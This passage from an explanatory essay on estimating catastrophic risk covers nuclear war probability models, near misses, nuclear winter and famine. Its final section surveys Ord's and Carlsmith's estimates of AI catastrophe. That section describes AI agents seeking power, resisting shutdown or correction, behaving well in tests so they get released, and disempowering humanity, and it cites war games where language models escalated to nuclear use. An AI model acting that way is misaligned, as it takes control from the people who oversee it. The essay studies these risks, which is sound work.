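The computer drew a value for each uncertain input and calculated the result, 10,000 times over. The median was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. In a second version, Barrett and colleagues assumed that no leader would believe an alarm that came out of the blue, so that only crises were dangerous. The median fell to 0.3% and the mean to 1%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. (Rowe and Beard's range of 0.001% to 7% seems to join the bottom of the second range to the top of the first.)

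The alarm counts are real data, though they were already 30 years old in 2013. There is almost no data on the most important human input, whether a leader would launch. In 1995 Russian operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leaders considered a response but decided against it. The method, which is equivalent to Laplace's rule, treats this as one trial with no launch and puts the chance of a launch at (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one in three. For a crisis there are no trials, so it gives one in two.

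These guesses imply that a crisis has, on average, a more than one in three chance of ending in war through a false alarm alone. That figure comes from dividing the 1% mean of the crisis-only version by the model's average chance of a crisis, which is about 2.7% a year. Because the 1% is rounded, the exact figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. The estimate matches Kennedy's odds, even though it leaves out every deliberate decision to escalate. Anyone who thinks it is too high has reason to think the model's headline figure is too high as well.

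Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the 37 years from 1975, in which no inadvertent war occurred. This record let them reject a best estimate above 8% a year, so it is consistent with their means of 1% and 2%, but they acknowledge that the test is weak. They expect some of their inputs to be too high, but the tree also omits many ways for the system to fail. They advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular outputs. The comparisons between policies are more informative. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each country secretly took its forces off alert half of the time, the median would fall to 0.5%.

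### Fourteen scenarios and sixty incidents

Neither model gives the total chance of nuclear war, because each covers only some of the routes and both deal only with the United States and Russia. Baum and colleagues tried to include every important route between any nuclear-armed states. They divide them into two kinds:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats × P(first strike given threat)) + (rate of false beliefs × P(launch given false belief)).

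The first term covers a state that strikes first, knowing it isn't under nuclear attack. Its six scenarios start with a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, each of which can escalate intentionally or unintentionally. In an unintentional case, a navy hunting ordinary submarines might sink one that carries nuclear missiles. The second term covers a state that believes it is retaliating. Four of its eight scenarios involve a real nuclear explosion that was not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack. The other four are false alarms caused by military exercises, harmless events that resemble an attack, human error or faulty equipment.

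All four factors tend to rise together. Tension makes threats and some kinds of false alarm more common, and makes leaders more likely to act on them. If a crisis doubled every factor in the formula, the rate of war would quadruple. An analyst who estimates each factor separately from an average year will therefore underestimate the total.

The paper matches these scenarios to 60 historical incidents, from the Second World War to the false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018. It gives no probability because Baum and colleagues thought that estimating the inputs would take "considerable guesswork" and would probably produce the wrong answer. The incidents can't be used directly to calculate a rate, either. American cases are over-represented because the United States is relatively open about them, and some cases fit several scenarios. More importantly, historians disagree about how close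 each incident came to war. The paper cites one study that finds many narrow escapes since 1945 and another that finds none.

### Near misses

Of the 60 incidents, 59 did not end in nuclear war. That could mean the world was nearly destroyed dozens of times, or that safeguards worked dozens of times, and counting can't settle the matter. At 59 incidents in 72 years, the rate is 0.82 a year. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next incident leads to war at 1/61. Multiplying the two gives 1.3% a year, almost exactly what the rule gives for 72 peaceful years with no information about incidents at all. With ten times as many incidents the answer would hardly change, because each one adds a source of danger and also a case in which the danger passed. (The same effect weakens the link between alarms and risk in Barrett and colleagues' fault tree, where fewer past alarms also mean less evidence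 that operators will catch the next one.)

We can learn more from a near miss by examining how it ended. On 27 October 1962, American ships used small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface near Cuba. The Americans meant the charges as signals and did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and only another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented a launch, so peace depended on which officers happened to be aboard. In other accounts, Arkhipov merely helped to calm Savitsky down and a launch was never close, in which case peace depended on ordinary military discipline.

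The rest of the crisis can also support either reading. Both leaders wanted to avoid war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given strict orders to avoid incidents, and his defence minister persuaded colleagues to withhold permission to use battlefield nuclear weapons. Kennedy resisted pressure from his generals to invade. But neither leader had full control of his own forces. On the same day as the submarine incident, Soviet officers who could not reach their commander shot down an American spy plane without permission. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake.

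The false alarm of 26 September 1983 is just as ambiguous. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Relations with the United States were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and a more obedient officer might have passed the warning up. But ground radar hadn't confirmed the missiles, and several people above Petrov would also have had to believe the warning. Barrett and colleagues count the incident as a second-level alarm that went no further. Counting it instead as a third-level alarm on which nobody launched would lower their estimate of a leader's willingness to launch in calm times from one in three to one in four.

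The absence of nuclear war limits how dangerous past incidents can plausibly have been. If ten incidents each had a 30% chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of escaping all ten was under 3%, compared with about 90% if each had a 1% chance. A historian who claims there were many very close calls must therefore also claim that the world has been extraordinarily lucky. A few very close calls, or many fairly distant ones, require much less luck.

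Secrecy can lead to underestimates of the risk. Bennett warns in *Historical Case Study* that the known close calls are an incomplete and biased set, though they can still help to set a lower bound. The public learned only in 2002 that Soviet submarines had carried nuclear torpedoes during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Other governments have released far less than the United States has, so some serious incidents may still be unknown.

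### Can survivors trust the record?

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that, because of the anthropic shadow, survivors see too few catastrophes in their past. In its simplest form the argument uses two numbers. P is the chance of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q is the chance that such a catastrophe leaves no observers. Among the worlds that still have observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

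P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of killing everybody if it does. Only about 9% of the surviving worlds would have a catastrophe on record, so people who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. If the chance of it killing everybody were 10% instead, the share would be 47%, close to the true 50%. A nuclear war that left even a small number of people alive would appear in their history, so the 81 years without one can be very misleading only if nuclear war would probably kill everybody.

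The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no such bias even for catastrophes that leave no observers. The basic reason is that survival is itself evidence of lower risk. If any nuclear war would cause extinction, and the yearly chance of war were either 0.1% or 3%, humanity would have a 92% chance of surviving 81 years at the lower rate and an 8% chance at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after 81 years of survival, favour the lower one by about eleven to one.

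The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Someone who takes it as given learns nothing about the risk from having survived, because observers in a safe world and a dangerous one would all report that they had survived. Thomas's side has the stronger argument. John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who is still alive after a large firing squad fires. The prisoner has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. By the same reasoning, Laplace's 1/83 needs no correction for survivorship, whatever its other faults.

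### The inputs in 2026

The published models describe a calmer period than the present. As recently as 2016, Barrett wrote in *False Alarms, True Dangers* that neither the United States nor Russia was actively threatening the other with war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes tensions between the United States and each of China, Russia and North Korea as serious enough to make a major conventional war between nuclear-armed states a realistic possibility.

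These tensions affect the first term in Baum and colleagues' scenarios. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States, Britain and France armed Ukraine, so the conflict is a direct war for one nuclear power and a proxy war for three others. In May 2025, nuclear-armed India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days. Baum and colleagues consider direct wars more likely to escalate than proxy wars, because they threaten a nuclear-armed state's own security.

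Updating Hellman's figures changes little. One crisis in the 66 years since 1960 gives a rate of 1.5% a year, and counting Ukraine as a second raises it to 3%. With his original chances of escalation, the range becomes about 0.015% to 0.76% a year, compared with his 0.02% to 0.5%. Nearly all of the range's width still comes from the guesses about escalation.

The fault tree's estimate is much more sensitive to crises. It assumes that the United States and Russia are in crisis only about 0.16% of the time. If all of 2022 had been a crisis of the kind it describes, the estimated chance of an inadvertent launch that year would have been above 50%. Either the war in Ukraine is not such a crisis, or the model's assumptions about how people behave in one are too pessimistic.

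Arms control is harder to fit into the three models, none of which has an input for the number of warheads. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and exchanges of data. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. A larger arsenal would mainly affect the damage from a war, but the loss of information could affect the chance of one, since a government that knows less about its rival's forces could more easily misread them. A separate 1988 agreement, under which the two countries announce launches of long-range missiles, is more directly relevant to false alarms and doesn't depend on New START.

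AI could change several of the models' inputs. Software that interprets sensor data accurately would reduce false alarms, and faster interpretation would give leaders more time, which Barrett and colleagues identify as one of the most influential factors. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test such software on. AI could also weaken the safeguard of requiring two types of sensor to agree. Suppose satellites and radar each give a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently. Both would then give one on the same day once in a million days. If a single AI program interprets both sets of data and misreads them together on one day in 10,000, joint false alarms become about a hundred times as common.

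Human control over launches would not remove this problem. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who keeps that authority may still rely on AI for warnings, advice or assessments of the enemy's intentions. Officers may also find it harder to overrule a warning system, as Petrov did, if the system is usually right. If AI made it easier to find submarines at sea, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first. That risk belongs in the other half of the formula.

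*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) provides some evidence on AI advice from war games in which five language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. However, those models are now badly out of date, and the simulated leaders faced no real consequences. There is no historical record of AI in these roles, so for now any estimate of its effect on the chance of war would be a judgement, like the last two steps in Hellman's chain.

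### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the most famous measure of nuclear danger, is of no use in these calculations. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published it since 1947, and a board of experts now decides each year how close to midnight to set it. In January 2026 they set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

The Clock doesn't give a probability, because it specifies neither a precise event nor a period of time. Midnight stands for a man-made global catastrophe, which might come from nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or AI, and the board gives no date by which it might happen. There is also no rule for converting seconds into percentages. The Clock stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis, so if the time to midnight measured risk, the world would have been about five times as dangerous in January 2026 as in October 1962.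 The first setting was also seven minutes, which Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed the Clock for the magazine's cover, chose because it looked good.

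## Estimating whether a nuclear war would end civilization or cause extinction

A nuclear war would have an infinite impact only if a long series of events followed it. Warheads would have to set cities on fire, and the fires would have to lift enough soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, to block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Famine would then have to bring down the societies that survived the bombing, and the survivors' descendants would have to fail to rebuild.

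Soot gets most of the attention because it could kill people far from any target. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a Stanford University lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives rough estimates of the death toll. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, a number close to the world's population. Toon considers the deaths from blast and burns relatively easy to calculate and the environmental deaths hard to predict.

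### Weapons and fires

Analysts know roughly how many warheads each country has but have to guess how many its leaders would use and where they would aim them. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee's review of the science for the US Congress, proposed four scenarios for future models: 2,000 warheads in a large war between major powers, 400 in a moderate one, 150 between regional powers, and a single detonation. The committee assumed each country would fire about half its arsenal and keep the rest to deter others. Some earlier studies assumed countries would fire everything, and many used tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles contain. The committee warned that the actual number of warheads used in any of its scenarios could be much higher or lower.

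Evidence on how cities burn after a nuclear attack is limited, because only two have been attacked and they burned differently. Hiroshima's fires merged into a firestorm, a single blaze that draws in air from all sides and sends up a tall column of smoke, but Nagasaki's did not. Modern cities also differ from those of 1945 in their materials, layout and fire safety. The National Academies say that a blast wave can put out flames as well as start fires, and that nobody understands well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings.

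Modellers turn these facts and guesses into an amount of soot with a simple product:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that rises high enough.

If each of the five inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 32.

### Whether the soot reaches the stratosphere

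The last input in that product is the most disputed. Rain and contact with the ground remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can last for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and lifts the soot higher. Satellites and other instruments observed this after large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, whose smoke rose high into the stratosphere and lasted for months. But those plumes contained only 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes of soot. The standard estimate for a small nuclear war is 5 million tonnes, at least 250 times as much.

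That estimate comes from a scenario in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), by Alan Robock of Rutgers University and colleagues, found that a war of this size would cool the planet and reduce rainfall for years, although the bombs would have less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals. Michael Mills and colleagues later used a more complete climate model in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014). They calculated that the soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. About a third of the soot would remain after a decade, whereas the fastest of the earlier rates would leave only 8%. The soot would also destroy 20% to 50% of the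 ozone over populated areas, letting in more ultraviolet light.

Reisner and colleagues (2018), a group at Los Alamos, simulated the burning cities in more detail than the 2007 and 2014 studies and reached the opposite conclusion. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire, the smoke plume and the global climate. It found small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. The results differed mainly because less soot reached the stratosphere. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), the simulated fires put about 4 million tons of carbon into the air, compared with up to 5 million in the earlier work, but it did not stay there because the fires were too weak to push much of it that high.

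Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little fuel and had stopped its fire simulation too early. Reisner and colleagues defended their conclusion in a published 2019 response. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the Los Alamos study with the one by Mills and colleagues, attributes the disagreement to how the two teams treat the source of the soot and what kind of fire they expect.

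A third group's results help to explain the gap. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) simulated individual fire plumes for the same 100-bomb war and fed the soot into a global model. According to ZME Science's summary, fires in dense urban areas would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect on the climate. So both sides could be roughly right about the fires they chose to model. The higher soot estimates seem more plausible if leaders aimed at crowded city centres, but governments keep their targeting plans secret. The dispute also covers only 100 small bombs, and neither side's answer settles what thousands of larger ones would do.

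### Cooling, harvests and famine

The most detailed famine estimates come from Lili Xia of Rutgers, Robock, Toon and colleagues, who published them in *Nature Food* in 2022. They started with six amounts of soot that different wars might put into the stratosphere, without modeling the fires, and used a climate model to estimate how the soot would change temperature, sunlight and rain. They then used a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model to estimate the catch at sea. From these results, they added up the calories available in each country.

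| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

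The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war of the United States and its allies against Russia, with attacks on China as well. At its coldest, the air over farmland would be 1.5°C cooler than normal in the smallest scenario and almost 15°C cooler in the largest. Calories from the four crops would fall by 7% with 5 million tonnes of soot, by up to 50% with 47 million, and by about 90% with 150 million.

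The famine figures also depend on assumptions about what people would do. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop, that people would eat all stored food in the first year, and that farmers would give half of their animals' grain to people. They also assumed that each country would feed as many of its people as possible and give the rest nothing. This last assumption is a method of counting, not a prediction. It gives the fewest deaths that a country's own food allows, because more equal shares could leave more people with too little to survive.

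In the smallest scenario, the end of trade matters more than the soot. The paper's figures imply that if trade stopped but harvests stayed normal, about 5% of people, or 350 million, would go without food. That is more than the 255 million in the table, because the war scenario also assumes that people eat half of the animal feed. By the paper's calculations, there would be enough food for everybody even with 47 million tonnes of soot if countries shared it equally, households wasted none, and people ate all the crops that now feed livestock. So the estimate of 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario depends partly on a guess about how countries would behave. With 150 million tonnes, the world's food supply would fall by more than 70% under any of the paper's assumptions, and sharing could not save most people.

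Xia and colleagues left out adaptations such as hardier crops, greenhouses, seaweed and food made by microbes, which could reduce the toll. They also left out factors that could increase it, including fuel and fertiliser shortages, ultraviolet damage to crops, radioactive contamination and sudden killing frosts. It is unclear which omissions matter more. The climate results for every scenario above 5 million tonnes came from a single run of one model.

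The largest scenario may involve too many weapons, since its 4,400 warheads are more than twice the 2,000 in the National Academies' largest war. But halving the number of warheads would not necessarily halve the soot. In the table, going from 250 to 500 weapons of the same size adds only 27% more soot, presumably because the first ones hit the places with the most to burn. On the other hand, many warheads in a real war would probably be aimed at missile silos and airfields, which have much less to burn than cities.

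### What official reviews have concluded

The National Academies did not settle the dispute over soot. Their committee ran no models, did not estimate the consequences of any of its four scenarios, and excluded radioactive fallout because Congress had not asked for it. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well once they know how much soot is in the stratosphere, but that they understand much less about how weapons would be used, how fires would behave, how ecosystems would respond and how society would be affected. It concluded that these uncertainties accumulate from one step to the next and prevent precise estimates of the consequences of any given war. Its main recommendation is for several modelling groups to run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

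The United Nations is conducting a broader review. UNA-UK reports that in a committee vote on 1 November 2024, 144 states, including China, supported a new scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December. The panel has 21 experts and will cover radiation as well as climate, farming, health and the economy, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The United Nations last carried out a study of this kind in 1988. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's head of disarmament, says in the speech *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* that the panel first met in September 2025, and mentions only twenty members.

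The panel, whose report is due in 2027, was still working on its assessment when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) appeared in November 2026. IPPNW (2026), an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, told a UN conference in December that the World Health Organization is separately updating its assessment of the health effects for the first time in over thirty years.

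### Why billions of deaths would not mean extinction

In Xia and colleagues' worst case, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in their data are left without food. After subtracting the direct deaths as well, about a billion people would still be alive two years after the war. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but far from extinction.

The survivors would be spread unevenly. In the worst case, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people, but Australia could feed a much larger share because its wheat harvest would shrink only slightly or even grow. New Zealand would also suffer less than most. Both countries are in the Southern Hemisphere, far from the most likely targets. They would probably have to cope with many refugees and the loss of imported fuel, medicines and machine parts, but they would begin with working governments, universities and farms.

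In a 2012 interview, Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked with Robock on the 2007 study, put the chance that 150 million tonnes of soot would kill everyone at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. RAND, an American research organisation, also judged in a 2025 study of extinction scenarios that existing arsenals would probably not kill everyone. Toon's lecture abstract cites the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago as a precedent, describing its environmental damage as similar in kind but more extreme. About 75% of known species went extinct, while the rest survived without stored food, tools or an understanding of what was happening.

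In a 2020 essay, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether the collapse of civilization would lead directly to extinction. She considered catastrophes that kill between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. Even the worst of these would leave about 800,000 people, and she thought it fairly unlikely that they would die out within a generation. They would live in many separate groups, so no single famine, feud or disease would be likely to kill everyone. Some would already know how to farm, fish or forage. The survivors would also inherit tools, buildings, books and whatever food remained.

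Her point about food works best for a disaster that kills quickly. If the world had three months of food in storage and a pandemic killed 90% of people in a few weeks, that food would last the survivors two and a half years. In a nuclear winter, most victims would starve slowly and eat the stored food before they died. Survivors would then depend on what they could still grow or catch, so places like Australia and New Zealand matter more to the argument than stored food.

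### Whether the survivors would rebuild

A permanent collapse of civilization would count as an infinite impact even if humanity survived. Such a collapse might spread well beyond the countries at war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's white paper *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that the systems that supply food, water, energy and finance depend on each other and have little spare capacity. Even a limited war could therefore raise food prices, cut off power and water, and overwhelm governments far from the fighting. Speakers at a June 2026 meeting described in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) raised similar concerns about supply chains.

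Neither source gives a probability of collapse, and history is only a weak guide. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and Europe's states, churches and universities carried on. But most medieval Europeans lived close to the fields that fed them, whereas a modern city would run out of food within days if lorries stopped delivering it.

Rodriguez wrote separately about whether survivors would regain modern technology. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could do it again. But the Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and every later country had an example to copy, so nobody can tell from the historical record whether industrialization was likely or lucky. Survivors would at least know that it was possible. They would also find refined metal in the ruins, and many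 would live near libraries.

Recovery could still fail in several ways. People have already extracted most of the coal and oil that can be reached with simple tools, so a second industrial revolution might have to run on charcoal, water power and the remaining fossil fuels. Much technical knowledge exists only on computers or in the heads of specialists. Survivors might also fight another war. If the National Academies are right that countries would use only half their arsenals, thousands of warheads could remain. A society that rebuilt its technology might also be a permanent tyranny.

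Even if recovery took thousands of years, the delay alone would not make failure likely. Ord puts the combined risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about one in 10,000 per century. If survivors needed another 10,000 years to get back to where the world is now, that risk would add up to about 1%. It could be higher, since they would presumably be more vulnerable than an industrial society. The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and recovery in one region would be enough.

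### Ord's one in a thousand

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within the next century at about one in 1,000, which is 20 times the 0.005% in the 2015 report. He presents this figure as a judgement rather than a calculation, and says that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 0.03% to 0.3% for nuclear war. He doubts that even a full nuclear winter would kill everyone. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, for example, would in his view probably survive with most of their technology.

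Ord did not publish a chain of probabilities, but we can work out what his figure implies. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the century is 10%, one such war in 100 would have to end in an existential catastrophe. At the ends of Hellman's range, it would be one in 20 if the chance of war is 2%, and about one in 390 if it is 39%.

If Oman is right, extinction by nuclear winter can account for very little of Ord's total. Even if a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot were certain, Oman's highest estimate would contribute only 0.01%, a tenth of Ord's figure. The rest has to come from a collapse without recovery, from larger arsenals that countries might build later in the century, or from the chance that Oman's reasoning is mistaken. That last possibility could matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that scientists have badly misjudged how survivable a severe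 nuclear winter is, and a 10% chance of extinction if they have. Those two guesses alone would give a 0.1% chance of extinction after such a winter, at least ten times Oman's estimate.

In a 2024 talk called *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord thought nuclear risk had risen since the book came out, citing the war in Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. He did not give a new number to replace his earlier estimate of one in 1,000.

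### Which uncertainty matters most

A simple model multiplies the probabilities of a full-scale nuclear war this century, a severe nuclear winter given such a war, and a permanent failure to recover (including extinction) given such a winter. With illustrative values of 10%, 30% and 3%, the result is 0.09%, close to Ord's figure. The table varies one probability at a time, holding the other two at these values, to show how much each affects the result. The range for war is Hellman's, and the other two ranges are guesses.

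| What varies | Low value | High value | Result at low value | Result at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale war | 2% | 39% | 0.018% | 0.35% |
| Chance of severe winter after a war | 5% | 80% | 0.015% | 0.24% |
| Chance of failed recovery after such a winter | 0.1% | 30% | 0.003% | 0.9% |

The chance of failed recovery affects the result most. Its range spans a factor of 300, compared with about 20 for the chance of war and 16 for the chance of severe winter, and the result changes in proportion to each because it is their product. Someone who was sure that survivors had at least a 99% chance of rebuilding could lower the top of the range in the last row from 0.9% to 0.03%. But it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure, because there has never been a global collapse to learn from.

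Resolving the dispute over soot would improve the estimate by much less. If new research showed that the chance of severe winter was exactly 30%, the combined range, with all three probabilities at their lowest or all at their highest, would shrink from about 94,000-fold to about 6,000-fold. The same research would be much more useful for predicting how many people would die, since a severe winter could add several billion deaths.

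Halving any one of the three probabilities would halve the final risk, however uncertain the others are. Only lowering the chance of war would also save the people the bombs would kill directly, so none of this means that governments should concentrate on helping survivors rebuild.

The model also leaves out wars that destroy civilization without a severe winter, for example by wrecking power grids and trade. With the same illustrative values, 7% of centuries would contain a full-scale war without a severe winter. If one in 100 of those wars led to permanent collapse, the total risk would rise from 0.09% to 0.16%.

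## Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe from a chain of premises

Estimates for nuclear war can draw on false alarms, past crises and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has no comparable record, because no AI system has taken power from a government. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, contrasts AI takeover with cyberattacks, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. He concludes that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and only partly from chance. He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die that has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six, and knowing more about how dice roll would not narrow that range.

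Past cases don't provide a reliable base rate for an AI catastrophe. Earlier inventions haven't wiped out humanity, but none of them was better than its inventors at planning and persuasion. Some authors point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. Estimators therefore have to argue from how AI might develop, and their numbers express how convincing they find each step of the argument.

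### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within the next century at one in ten. That is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. It also matches the top of the 0–10% range that the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report gave for an infinite impact from AI.

Ord starts from a view he considers typical among experts, that AI agents have about a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He then argues that humanity controls its own future because of its mental abilities, so more capable agents could take that control away. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such agents would share human values. If they didn't, they would have reasons to stop people from switching them off or correcting them, because an agent can't achieve its goals once it is switched off.

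Ord puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance that such AI arrives at 50%, which implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if it arrives. His estimate already accounts for the efforts people will make to prevent catastrophe. He gives his estimates a threefold margin of error, so the range for the 10% figure is about 3% to 30%.

That one in five covers most of the argument, including how hard AI is to control, how cautious the companies that build it are, and the chance of recovering from a mistake. Someone who thinks it should be one in fifty can't tell from the number which of these they disagree with Ord about. Carlsmith, who was a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assigned a separate probability to each.

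### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful, since money, computers and influence help with almost anything. An AI system with a faulty goal might therefore try to gain power even though nobody asked it to. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and can't outwit the people trying to contain it.

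He gives the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises all concern the period up to 2070, which he chose because he and many of his readers should live to see whether he was right.

| Premise | Meaning | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Building advanced AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
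| Alignment difficulty | Agents that won't seek power are much harder to build than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some agents in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

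In full, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

**Timing.** The agents in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith's 65% is his own forecast, informed by expert opinion and by other research at Open Philanthropy.

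**Incentives.** Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks. They might also emerge as by-products of making AI more sophisticated. He assigns the remaining 20% mostly to the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the work just as well without being agents in this sense.

**Alignment difficulty.** Developers train current AI systems by searching for ones that perform well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that result. A system might also behave well in tests in order to be released. Carlsmith still gives this premise a 40% chance of being true. He thinks that training heavily against visible power-seeking might be quite effective, that tests would expose many faults, and that the threat of lawsuits and regulation would make dangerous systems less attractive. To count as aligned, an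 agent also only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually meets.

**High-impact failures.** Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react. Companies would also have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster, which would cost roughly as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. But he also expects there to be many developers, some less cautious than others. The least responsible would use risky systems first and pressure the others to follow.

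**Disempowerment.** A trillion dollars of damage is very far from the end of human control. Carlsmith thinks the world might well respond effectively at that point, but that its prospects would be poor because earlier safeguards would already have failed.

**Catastrophe.** The remaining 5% covers the chance that the AI systems would create a good future by themselves. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about this premise.

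He would add a percentage point or two to the product for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly. He also tried low and high values for each premise, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. His note on the change doesn't give new values for the premises, but expecting faster AI progress can't explain the whole increase. Even if the premises on timing and incentives were certain, the product would be only 9.9%. Either he had also become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or he was giving more weight to scenarios outside the chain.

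Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates are closer than they look. Ord's covers a century, while Carlsmith's original estimate covers about 50 years. If the relevant AI arrives, Ord's chance of catastrophe is 20% and Carlsmith's is about 8%.

### The same premises, other numbers

Twelve reviewers gave Carlsmith their own estimates. The lowest total was 0.00002% and the highest was above 77%, nearly four million times as large. The median was just under 3%.

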